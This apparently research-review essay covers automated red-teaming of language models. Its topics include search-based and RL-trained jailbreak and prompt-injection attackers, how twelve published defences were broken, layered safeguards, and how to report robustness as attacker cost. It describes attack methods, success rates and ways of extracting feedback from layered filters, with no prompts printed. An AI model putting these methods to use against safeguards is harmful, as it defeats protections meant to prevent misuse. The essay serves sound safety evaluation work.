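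On a second set of 50 requests about catastrophic risks, PAIR succeeded more often, but stronger attackers still did better and the curves kept their shape. It is less clear whether this pattern will continue. Panfilov and colleagues use it to predict that human red teamers, whom they treat as an attacker scoring 89.8%, will become less effective as models overtake them. This prediction assumes that a person's skill at finding jailbreaks corresponds to a test score, and that future attacks will resemble these four.

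### How far a better search moves the curve

The main curve uses the most successful attack for each pair of models, so it already includes the benefit of search. When Panfilov and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each attack, the curves for stronger attacks were further to the left, meaning the same attacker model could succeed against a more capable target. TAP did best when the capability gap between attacker and target was wide.

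All four attacks made nearly the same number of attempts, so the comparison is close to equal-budget. PAP, which did not use the target's replies, was the weakest overall. It still beat the others against some of the best-defended targets, so feedback did not always help.

A shift in the curve can be expressed as a gain in attacker ability. If a better search moves the curve by 0.5, it helps as much against any target as replacing an attacker that scores 50% with one that scores 62%. With the median values, this shift raises the success rate from 31% to 52% when attacker and target are equal, but only from 1.4% to 3.3% when the gap is −2. The real benefit may shrink faster than these figures suggest as the gap widens, because the curves for stronger attacks were also steeper.

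However, 25 attempts is a small budget. Hughes and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 per request, and their success rates were still rising at that limit. The curves show what a weak model can do with a modest search, and a larger budget would presumably raise them.

### Small attackers against recent Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) more recently tested fairly small open-weight attackers against much more capable targets. It extends *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, in which fixed disguises almost always failed. Both studies come from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The attacker had 32 billion parameters in the first round and 27 billion in the second, and neither model refused harmful requests. The test set had 7,826 requests in ten categories, from copyright infringement to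 cybersecurity and child safety.

| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Repeated refinement (PAIR) | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not run |
| One-shot persuasion (PAP) | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Static templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

The first three rows give the share of requests broken. The last row gives the share of attempts that succeeded, because the study tried six templates on each request. The PAIR tests covered only part of the test set.

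Search appeared to make up for a good deal of the attacker's weakness. With the same attacker model, TAP broke nearly three times as many requests as PAP against Opus 4.8, and about 12 times as many against Fable 5. But TAP could send many prompts per request, while PAP sent only one. If PAP had an independent 3.0% chance on every try, three tries would break 8.7% of requests, slightly more than TAP did against Opus 4.8. Against Fable 5.1, two tries would break 14.7%. Repetition would achieve less than this in practice because real requests vary in difficulty. Even so, the study can't show how much of TAP's advantage came from feedback and how much from extra attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many conclusions in red teaming rest on comparing attack success rates that measure different things.

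The timing of the successes also suggests that feedback played a limited part. Just over half of TAP's successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came in the first step, and in TAP's standard design the attacker model writes those prompts before seeing any reply. By the third step, few new successes appeared. For these attackers, much of the benefit of tree search probably came from trying several versions of a request.

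### How the judging affected these results

The rates in the table count only replies that a second check confirmed as harmful. During each attack, a fast scorer flagged apparent successes. Five judge models from different companies then reviewed the flagged replies, and at least four had to agree. This table shows the share of flagged replies that the judges confirmed.

| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
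|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 54.4% | 59.9% | 93.8% |
| PAIR | 15.5% | 29.6% | Not run |
| PAP | 55.2% | 54.1% | 71.8% |

PAIR's low confirmation rates suggest that the study underestimated the attack. Against Opus 4.8, PAIR had 333 confirmed successes and a confirmation rate of 15.5%, so the scorer flagged about 2,150 of the 4,346 requests as successes, and the judges rejected about 1,800 of those. Because PAIR stops at the first reported success, these false positives probably ended about four in ten searches early. The same calculation for TAP against Opus 4.8 gives about 7%.

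TAP's high confirmation rate against Fable 5.1 probably has a different explanation. The attacker model did its own scoring in that test and may have been stricter than the first-round scorer. A strict scorer reports fewer false successes but can miss real ones, and any it missed never reached the five judges.

The choice of final judges also affected the results. The first version of the study used a majority vote of three judges and reported that the strongest search broke 11.5% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 6.1% against Fable 5. The stricter panel reduced these to 8.5% and 5.0%. One of the original judges had accepted almost everything, so a majority usually required only one of the other two to accept. Franco also tried every possible threshold for the five judges. Fable 5 was the most resistant model at every threshold, but the order of the other two models varied.

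### Was the newer model weaker, or its attacker stronger?

Fable 5.1 looks much less resistant to one-shot persuasion (PAP) than Fable 5, but it also faced a newer attacker model. Franco argues that the newer attacker can't explain the whole difference, because a stronger attacker should have raised success by roughly the same amount for every attack. PAP's success rate rose about 18-fold, while that of TAP, a search attack, rose less than twofold and fell in one category of harm.

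The first part of this argument is doubtful if search can compensate for a weak attacker. A better model would then help most when it gets only one try, and less when a search gives it many. Suppose the old attacker has a 1% chance of success per try and the new one has a 5% chance. The new attacker is five times as likely to succeed with one try, but only about 2.3 times as likely with 50 independent tries (92% versus 39%). The uneven increase could therefore come partly from the change of attacker. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but the study did not do this.

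The targets also differed in how often they replied, which affects comparisons of attack success. Across TAP and PAP, Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty reply to 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5 to 56.1% and Fable 5.1 to 76.4%. Among attempts that got a reply, TAP's success rates were 10.1% against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. PAP's success rates still differed widely, at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% respectively.

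These adjusted rates help explain why the models differ, but the rates in the first table are more useful for judging risk, because an empty reply protects against misuse as well as a written refusal does. The rates in the first table still don't account for the output filters and account monitoring that a deployed product may have, which would lower an attacker's success further.

### Training a small attacker

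Search doesn't make a weak attacker model stronger, because it leaves the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning does change the model, so what it learns on one request can help with the next. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that such training could break the link between test scores and attack success, because it might make a model much better at attacking without raising its general ability.

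In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) trained an attacker model with 8 billion parameters. Its success rate rose from 33.9% to 85% on the kinds of harmful goal it had seen in training, but only from 20.9% to 29.4% on new kinds. Another version reached 37.8% on the new kinds, but it had not done best in validation, so a tester choosing between the two in advance would probably have picked the first.

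These targets were small open models, so we can learn little from them about wide capability gaps. The comparison also doesn't account for repeated tries. If each try by the untrained model had an independent 33.9% chance of success, at least one of three tries would succeed 71% of the time. The trained model's successful attacks were also slightly more alike, on average, than the untrained model's.

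The gain was much larger in a test with harder tasks. Nellessen and Kachman (2026), in *David vs. Goliath*, trained a small model to talk a 32-billion-parameter AI agent into misusing its tools, for example by revealing private data. On the hardest held-out tasks, the untrained attacker succeeded 1.7% of the time and the trained one 67.0%. Software checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, so errors by a judge can't explain the difference. The training took 156 GPU-hours, which is within reach of a small research group.

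Some of what the model learned carried over to other targets. Without further training, it succeeded 56.0% of the time against Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash. But transfer is often incomplete. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) found that attackers trained against one model did somewhat worse against others, and that attacks transferred better when the training target was better defended.

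### When training cannot start

Like search, training needs some successes to learn from. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied this problem using prompt injection in *Climbing the Hill*. When they trained an attacker with 4 billion parameters directly against two models in the GPT-5.6 family, its success rate stayed at zero because it never had a success to learn from.

The training method they used writes a batch of K prompts for the same task and compares their results. If every prompt fails, the batch shows nothing about which was better, and the same is true if every prompt succeeds. When each prompt has a chance s of success, the chance that a batch contains both outcomes is

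1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ

With ten prompts per batch and s = 1%, about 9.6% of batches are useful. With s = 0.01%, about 0.1% are, and with s = 0 no amount of training helps. A search faces the same limit when every reply is an identical refusal.

Yin and colleagues got around this problem by training the attacker against easier targets first. Given ten attempts per test case, the same small model then succeeded on most cases against one of the GPT-5.6 models and on just under half against the other. It also succeeded against newer models it had never trained against. The order of targets mattered because if the next target was too much harder than the last, the attacker again had almost no successes to learn from.

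This is an important exception to the capability-gap curve. A small general-purpose model went from never succeeding to often succeeding against a much stronger target, and there is no reason to think its general knowledge had improved. However, the result is for prompt injection, and refusals of openly harmful requests may be harder to overcome this way.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI has trained an attacker on a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI started with GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it against a changing group of defender models. Training rewarded the attacker for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. It used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent main models. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use.

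OpenAI's tests help separate the effects of ability, search and training. The first test used prompt-injection scenarios from a public competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. It did much better when it could try attacks on the target and revise them. GPT-Red did better still, even with the same number of calls to the target. It succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026).

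The comparison with humans is less clear than the one between models because people and software worked under different limits. Wallace and colleagues also caution that GPT-Red isn't better than human testers at everything, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses.

In another experiment, Wallace and colleagues isolated the effect of feedback. They gave an untrained attacker model a fixed number of calls to the target, and the model either made independent attempts or saw each result before writing the next one. It succeeded more often with feedback, and the advantage grew with the number of calls. The comparison between TAP and PAP on the Claude models lacked this equal-budget test, which shows that a capable attacker can learn from replies.

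Search did not close the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red on harder tasks. Both worked through ten data-theft scenarios using the same surrounding software, which let them carry lessons from one task to the next. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept progressing. The result comes from only ten scenarios and three runs of each model, but it suggests that more computation was not enough to replace what GPT-Red had learned.

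An attacker's advantage can also disappear when developers train against it. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the conversation itself. Later results from Yin and colleagues show that this did not make the whole GPT-5.6 family resistant to other attackers. GPT-Red also had less training on ordinary jailbreaks, so these figures are weak evidence of how well it would overcome refusals of harmful requests.

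### Where search can replace ability

Search can make up for a weaker model if the model sometimes succeeds and the attacker can keep trying. In Nellessen and Kachman's experiment, on the tasks each model could solve, the untrained model needed an average of 52.3 attempts per success and the trained model needed 1.3. An attacker could therefore make up for much of the missing skill by making about 40 times as many attempts.

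Feedback can reduce the extra search a weaker attacker model needs, but only if the model can use it. A search can keep the best prompts, but the attacker model has to infer from the reply which change to make next. A more capable model is likely to do this better. If the model never generates the first useful change, the search has no improved prompt to keep.

The choice between search and training also depends on how many harmful requests the attacker wants answered. Search adds work to every request, while most of the work of training is done once. Suppose training takes 100,000 calls to the target and reduces the calls needed per success from 50 to 2. It then saves 48 calls per success, so it takes about 2,100 successes to make up for the calls used in training. With these numbers, an attacker would do better to search unless they want thousands of harmful answers.

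An attacker may not need to do either, because better open-weight models keep appearing. On the median curve from Panfilov and colleagues, replacing an attacker model that scores 60% with one that scores 80% raises the success rate against a target that scores 80% from 8% to 31%, with no change to the search or the target. They therefore recommend retesting existing systems whenever a substantially stronger open-weight model comes out.

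## Does testing one attacker model at a time give false assurance?

New open-weight models can make a safeguard test out of date. A test may also mislead from the start, if the evaluator tries several attacker models separately and a real attacker combines them. The argument that separate tests give false assurance has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A claim that a safeguard works covers every attacker within some budget.
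2. A composite attacker can beat each of its parts within that budget.
3. Real attackers can build such composites.
4. So a safeguard can pass a test against every part and still fail, and passing those tests does not support the claim.

### What a safeguard claim covers

In computer security, premise 1 is close to a definition. Nasr and colleagues point out that formal security properties usually cover every possible attacker within stated limits on computation.

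AI developers make claims that differ widely in scope. One of Anthropic's deployment standards requires measures that make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. That covers attackers in general, so premise 1 applies. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, which describes a newer version of the classifiers that screen Claude's conversations, makes the narrower claim that nobody has yet discovered a universal jailbreak. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards, which in November 2026 was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on requests about chemical weapons.

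If a safeguard held against one named attacker for 25 attempts, a report of that result is true whatever other attackers can do. It can give false assurance when a reader treats it as a claim about attackers in general, which is usually what a customer or regulator wants to know about.

### Twelve defences and the attacks that broke them

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published the best-known evidence that defences can look much stronger than they are. They tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. The previously reported attack success rates for most of these defences were near zero. For each defence, they picked the general attack method they thought most likely to work, tuned it and gave it a large budget.

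| Type of defence | Defence | Method | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Search | Above 95% |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | Search | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Search | About 90% or more |
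| Separate filter | PIGuard | Search | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | Search | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |

The rates cannot be compared between defences because the researchers mostly used each defence's original test. PIGuard was more resistant, but an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it.

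Some of the tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection against AI agents that includes a static attack template. Against GPT-5 Mini, the template never succeeded, with or without a defence. The search, which could make up to 800 queries per scenario, succeeded in 75% of scenarios when the model had no defence and in 47% to 81% depending on which of seven defences it had. An evaluator who ran only the template would have concluded that the undefended model was already secure.

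### Combination, tuning and budget

These results are strong evidence that a weak test can mislead, but much weaker evidence for premise 2. Nasr and colleagues did not run the parts of their attacks separately on the same budget. Their search differed from the static template in several ways at once. It had up to 800 tries instead of the template's one, a capable language model wrote the attacks, and another model graded the results so that later attacks could build on earlier ones.

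The number of queries gives some idea of how much feedback helped. The search wrote its attacks in batches of eight. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, it succeeded in every scenario, after a median of 13 queries. The 13th query falls in the second batch, so the search had little chance to learn from replies, and a dozen independent tries by the same model might have done nearly as well. Against GPT-5 Mini without a defence, the median was 58 queries in the scenarios where the search succeeded, or about seven batches, so feedback had more opportunity to help. The search usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries, so raising the limit would probably have added little to a single run.

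The results for MELON show the effect of tuning most clearly. This defence runs the agent a second time on a different task and checks whether it takes the same suspicious actions. The search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with a full description. The attack had the same parts in both cases, so the extra 19 percentage points came from knowledge of the defence.

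Nasr and colleagues argue that scoring attempts only as success or failure would make their search random, because the software could not detect partial progress. They therefore gave the attacker model the target's replies and a grade from 1 to 10. They did not measure how much the finer grades helped, and TAP did just as well with two-level scores in an experiment by Mehrotra and colleagues. Nasr and colleagues also did not run a simple control in which the same attacker model makes 800 independent attempts without seeing any replies.

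Premise 2 has better support from experiments that varied the parts. In the programming experiment by Jones and colleagues, for instance, two models together succeeded on 43% of tasks, while neither succeeded on more than about 3% alone. The random combinations that Timm and colleagues tested are weaker evidence, because there are no results for the individual techniques. Premise 2 is therefore true of some composites and targets, but nobody has shown that it holds for most.

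### The precedent from image classifiers

Image classifier researchers had the same problem with weak tests several years earlier. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers usually rate defences against this by robust accuracy, the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Testing with a weak attack overestimates this figure.

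*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks into a test called AutoAttack, which uses the same settings for every defence. Two of the attacks follow the classifier's gradients, using different loss functions. A third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake. The last, Square Attack, makes random changes and uses only the classifier's output scores. AutoAttack counts a picture as broken if any of the four succeeds.

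"Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks" applied AutoAttack to 49 defended classifiers whose output involved no randomness. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported, and for the other it was 0.03 percentage points higher. Accuracy was more than 10 points below the reported figure for 13 classifiers, including eight for which it was more than 30 points below.

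The table shows the robust accuracy of four of these classifiers under each attack.

| Classifier | Gradient attack 1 | Gradient attack 2 | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61.7% | 59.5% | 60.1% | 66.6% | 59.5% | 62.5% |
| B | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% | 66.9% |
| C | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| D | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |

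Classifier D shows most clearly why relying on one attacker is risky. Testing it with only the first gradient attack would have given a robust accuracy of 89.5%, but two other attacks defeat it completely. Using only FAB on classifier C would have revealed no weakness, even though its robust accuracy under all four attacks was 18.5%.

But AutoAttack hardly beat the best single attack in it. Across the 46 classifiers with full results in the main paper, its figure was at most 2.2 points below the best single attack's, and less than half a point below for 39 of the classifiers. AutoAttack also used more computation than any single attack in it, so even these small gains do not meet the equal-budget definition. Most of the improvement came from a better attack, the second gradient attack, which alone gave a lower figure than the original paper for 45 of the 49 classifiers.

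AutoAttack therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one in the argument. Testing with one attack can be badly misleading, but an evaluator who ran all four separately and took the worst result for each classifier would have been nearly right. This may be because the four attacks don't use each other's results, like fuzzers that don't share seeds. In EnFuzz, most of the gain came from sharing.

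Later work controls the number of queries more carefully. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that divides a fixed number of queries among a pool of attacks. At each step, it adds queries to the attack that would improve the overall result most per query. Given 4,000 queries, it could have used them all on repeated runs of one attack from different starting points, but it selected at least three attacks for each of four ways of measuring the size of a change to a picture. On one of those measures, the 4,000-query mixture matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 classifiers that had not been used to choose the mixture, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries. This suggests that a mixture can beat its component attacks with the same number of queries, but Scionis and colleagues don't report how the best single attack would have done with all 4,000.

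### Can real attackers build composites?

The components of a strong automated attack are easy to get. Nasr and colleagues based their search on an open-source optimisation program and noticed no completely new attack strategies in its results. A random search by Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks for two commercial models at an estimated cost of under $300 each. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that automated search, using accounts exempt from bans, had found universal jailbreaks against deployed classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI.

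Most attackers still cannot build some composites. For their reinforcement learning attacks, Nasr and colleagues used a closed model with no safety training, which outsiders could not have obtained. Others have used modest computing power to train small open models as attackers, but this requires writing the training software and a scoring function that the attacker model cannot exploit. In the StruQ test, the attacker model learned to repeat a string many times, which raised its score without being a meaningful success.

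Premise 3 is thus plausible for an attacker with programming skills and a few hundred dollars, but much less so for a novice who copies prompts from a forum, at least until someone packages the software. A developer who claims only to stop novices can reasonably leave some composites out of the test, provided they state this limit.

### How much assurance a pass gives

Passing separate tests is evidence that a safeguard is sound, and the evidence is stronger if weak safeguards would rarely pass the same tests. The conclusion is right that a pass is not proof, but it goes too far if it means that the tests are worthless.

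Suppose that half of all safeguards are weak, in that some affordable combination of components can break them, and that sound safeguards always pass testing. If 40% of the weak ones also pass when each component is tested against them separately, then 70% of all safeguards pass, and passing lowers the probability that a safeguard is weak from 50% to 29%. If 90% of the weak ones pass, that probability falls only to 47%, so passing is almost no evidence that a safeguard is sound.

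The image classifiers resemble the first case or something better, because nearly every weakness showed up against at least one attack. Task decomposition resembles the second, because both models can fail alone without revealing what the pair could do. Separate tests are most misleading when one component can use another's output, and much less so when the components merely take turns.

### Could one very strong attacker stand in for the rest?

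An evaluator could test with one attacker alone if that attacker succeeded wherever any feasible combination did. The second gradient attack in AutoAttack came close. Its figure was within six points of the full combination's for 45 of the 46 classifiers. For classifier C, though, it was 14 points too high, and Croce and Hein could discover this only by running the other attacks.

Finding such an attacker for language models is harder because attackers can't be ranked on a single scale of strength. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model, with 100 harmful requests. Under a genetic search, which recombines and selects prompts over many generations, a classifier reduced the attack success rate from 74% to 3%, while the other safeguards made little or no difference. An attacker model that rewrites its own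 prompts succeeded on 19% of requests against the same classifier, with a thirtieth of the search budget. An evaluator who ran only the genetic search would have underestimated the attack success rate about sixfold.

The objection is more persuasive when the evaluator has an attacker that outsiders can't use, such as GPT-Red, which may well be stronger than anything most attackers could assemble. But it may not cover every route. Testing with an attacker trained to make a target misbehave would not show what a weaker model can do with the target's harmless answers.

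### The set of composites has no end

Evaluators can't test every composite attacker, but they can't test a single attacker model exhaustively either, because it can write an unlimited number of prompts. Incomplete coverage is a reason to make narrower claims in both cases.

Testers can also choose a small set of attacks well. Scionis and colleagues selected their mixtures using 17 classifiers, then tried them on 13 others. They scored each mixture by how close it came to the combined result of every attack in the pool at full strength. The average scores on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the selection worked nearly as well on new targets.

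Language model evaluators should not expect such good coverage, because someone attacking a chatbot can write anything, whereas the image attackers in these tests could change the pixels only slightly. The mixtures also approximate only known attacks, and a new attack could do better than all of them. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences rather than a definitive one, and Timm and colleagues describe their own standard the same way.

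### Are skilled people the greater threat?

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants and the automated search tried the same kind of prompt injection in 29 shared scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. If people are the best attackers, perhaps evaluators should hire more of them and worry less about combinations of models.

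The best individual participant to try all 29 scenarios succeeded in 75%, only about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two people who tried them all. The 100% figure is the combined result of hundreds of people with different ideas, each making their own attempts, while the software ran once per scenario. The group was itself a kind of composite attacker, with more attempts than any one member. For most pairings of a model and a defence in the competition, fewer than one submission in ten succeeded.

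OpenAI's later results with GPT-Red also suggest that the human advantage is shrinking, at least for prompt injection. But companies still pay for human attacks. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the contest offers $300,000 in prizes for breaking models from leading AI companies. A good evaluation would include people as well as software, since a real attacker can use both. The success of human attackers is no reason to think that testing attacker models one at a time is enough.

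### Starving a search of feedback

Deployed systems can also make attacks harder to find without making the model itself more resistant. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes protection that combines model alignment with blocking safeguards and monitoring. A provider can ban accounts, limit queries and give the same refusal whichever safeguard blocked the request. An attack that works in a laboratory may then be impractical against the product.

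Suppose a system has an input filter and a model trained to refuse. One in 100 random changes to a prompt gets it past the filter, and one in 100 makes the model comply. The two effects are independent, and later changes don't undo earlier ones. If the system reveals which layer refused, the attacker needs about 100 tries to get past the filter, then keeps that change and needs about 100 more to get past the model, or 200 in all. If both layers give the same refusal, the attacker can't tell when a prompt has passed the filter. Both changes then have to appear in the same try, so the attacker needs about 10,000 tries (100 × 100).

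| Tries allowed | Chance of success if the layer is visible | Chance of success if the layer is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26% | 1% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 10% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 63% |

Account bans multiply this effect. If the provider closes an account after 50 refusals, the attacker needs about four accounts when the layer is visible and about 200 when it is hidden.

The benefit depends on the two layers failing on different prompts. Let f be the share of prompts that get past the filter, m the share that would get past the model, and ρ the correlation between the two. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the share that gets past both as

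f·m + ρ·√(f(1 − f)·m(1 − m))

If f and m are both 1%, a correlation of zero gives 0.01%, or one prompt in 10,000. A correlation of 0.1 raises this to about 0.11%, or one in 920. A correlation of 0.5 raises it to about 0.5%, or one in 200, and hiding the layer then no longer gives the provider much protection.

Measuring that correlation takes care. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that attacks on different safeguards tended to succeed on the same harmful requests. But two runs of the same attack on the undefended model also overlapped, and no pair of safeguards clearly overlapped more than those two runs did. Much of the overlap came from some requests being easier than others. The overlap also can't be used as ρ in the formula, because the attacker used different prompts against each safeguard. They therefore recommend no method for estimating the whole system's safety from separate tests. In every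 comparison precise enough to judge, combining the separate results made the full set of safeguards look safer than it was.

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, report a 71% success rate against a layered test system when the attacker could see which layer had refused. They recommend giving every refusal the same format and response time, since a fast refusal could reveal that the input filter had blocked the request. An attack developed on one system and then used on another, without any feedback from the second, still succeeded 33% of the time. Attackers can therefore practise on other systems, where the provider has no control over feedback or accounts.

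Query limits work best for models that are already fairly resistant. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that ten attempts per request were enough for the attack to succeed on every request against a small open model and on 96% against a larger one. A limit would have to be very low to protect either model, and ordinary users often need more than ten attempts to get a useful answer.

A provider can also distort the feedback instead of withholding it. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a defence for image classifiers that makes their output scores less useful to an attacker. The defence lowered attack success in every setting tested without reducing ordinary accuracy, and added about 15% to the running time. Chatbots that return only text already withhold such scores, but Nasr and colleagues gave the search each filter's confidence score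 when they tested separate filters. Their success rates of about 90% may therefore be higher than an attacker who sees only a refusal would achieve, although people in the competition got past the filters with less information.

A safeguard can look strong to an evaluator only because the attack lacked the information it needed to search effectively. Croce and Hein found an image classifier that kept 80% robust accuracy under one gradient attack but only 40% under all four attacks combined. Its outputs were so extreme that the computer rounded nearly all the gradients to zero, leaving the gradient attack without a usable signal. Dividing the outputs by a constant, which does not change the classifier's decisions, restored the signal and exposed much of the weakness. An evaluator can check a deployed system in a similar way by running the same search twice, once with ordinary refusals and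 once with refusals that show which layer blocked the request. If only the second run succeeds, the system's protection depends on keeping that information from attackers.

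## Reporting robustness as attacker effort

Hiding which layer refused a request makes an attack more expensive but not impossible, and a success rate alone doesn't measure the added expense. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 60 of 100 requests, a success rate of 60%. The first sends ten prompts per request at one cent each, for a total of $10, or about 17 cents per success. The second sends 500 prompts per request at two cents each, for a total of $1,000, or nearly $17 per success, which is a hundred times as much.

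### What to report

An evaluation should report the attack's success rate as a curve, showing the share of requests broken at each number of attempts, from one up to the most the tester could run. If the attack combines several components, readers also need to know what they are, what information the attack had access to, and when it stopped.

The parts include the generators, the judge, the search rule, any templates the attack started from, and any calls the tester made to tune it. Access covers whether the attacker saw scores or only text, whether it could tell which layer had refused, and whether its accounts were exempt from bans.

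The stopping rule can bias the reported success rate. Suppose each candidate has a 1% chance of success, and the tester stops at the first success and reports one divided by the number of candidates tried. If the third candidate happens to be the first to succeed, the tester reports 33%. Averaged over many such tests, the reported rate is p·ln(1/p)/(1 − p), where p is the true rate. For p = 1% this is about 4.7%, nearly five times the true rate. Fixing the number of candidates in advance avoids this bias.

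### The expected cost of a success

Let c be the cost of trying one candidate and p the chance that it succeeds. The attacker always pays for one candidate and, with probability 1 − p, is then back at the start. The expected number of candidates, E, therefore satisfies

E = 1 + (1 − p)E

which gives E = 1/p. The expected cost of a success is c/p.

A strong generator that costs $20 per candidate and succeeds 2% of the time costs an average of $1,000 per successful attack. A weak one that costs five cents per candidate and succeeds 0.01% of the time averages $500, so it is cheaper to use even though its success rate is 200 times lower.

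Averaging p over requests that differ in difficulty can make the expected cost look far too low. Suppose each candidate costs $1, and p is 2% for half the requests and 0.02% for the other half. The average p is about 1%, and dividing $1 by it gives about $99 per request. The actual expected cost is $50 for each easy request and $5,000 for each hard one, which averages $2,525. The formula works better for universal jailbreaks, because the attacker needs only one and p is the share of candidates that are universal.

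### What zero successes show

If a test of n candidates finds no successes, the tester can ask how large p could be without making that result surprising. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For n = 1,000, the limit is about 0.3%. At $20 per candidate, the expected cost of a success is then at least $20/0.003, or about $6,700.

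The upper limit on p is close to 3/n, so the floor on expected cost is about cn/3, a third of what the tester spent. If the tester in the example had spent $200,000 instead of $20,000 and still found nothing, the reported floor would be ten times as high for the same safeguard, so the floor depends on the size of the test as well as the strength of the safeguard.

It is also a lower bound only on the average cost, and a lucky attacker may pay much less. If p were 0.3%, an attacker who spent $1,000 on 50 candidates would have about a 14% chance of success.

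Most importantly, the limit applies only to candidates drawn in the same way as those in the test. It does not cover an adaptive search, which changes where its candidates come from as it learns. At $20 a try, the earlier four-change attack would cost an expected $2 billion with blind tries, but only about $8,000 with a search that can detect each change separately.

### The FAR.AI cost estimates

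FAR.AI's leaderboard study is a rare attempt to estimate the dollar cost of breaking real safeguards. Timm and colleagues divided what they spent on random search against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This gave $58 per jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so they report a lower bound of about $14,200 for those models.

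A second estimate is for an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak and wants to be sure it is reliable. This attacker applies the study's eight-request screen to each candidate and tests each one that passes with 103 attempts in total, including the first eight. That is enough to tell a 75% success rate from an 85% one fairly reliably. The table gives the range of costs across all domains except biology, where neither model had a universal jailbreak.

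| Estimate | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Spending divided by jailbreaks found | $58 | $278 |
| One reliable jailbreak, with screening | $102–$206 | $307–$581 |
| One reliable jailbreak, without screening | $719–$954 | $1,900–$6,200 |

With the same candidates and the same target, screening reduces the attacker's effort by a factor of about five to eleven. A search rule that writes no prompts can therefore reduce that effort as much as a much better generator can.

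The second estimate also corrects for near-duplicates. Timm and colleagues measure the overlap between two jailbreaks as the number of techniques they share divided by the number that either uses, excluding techniques common to every candidate. Suppose a search finds ten equally good jailbreaks and every pair has an overlap of one half. The effective number of distinct jailbreaks is 10²/(10 + 90 × ½), or about 1.8, so the correction multiplies the estimate by 10/1.8, or about 5.5. If the jailbreaks had no overlap, the estimate would not change.

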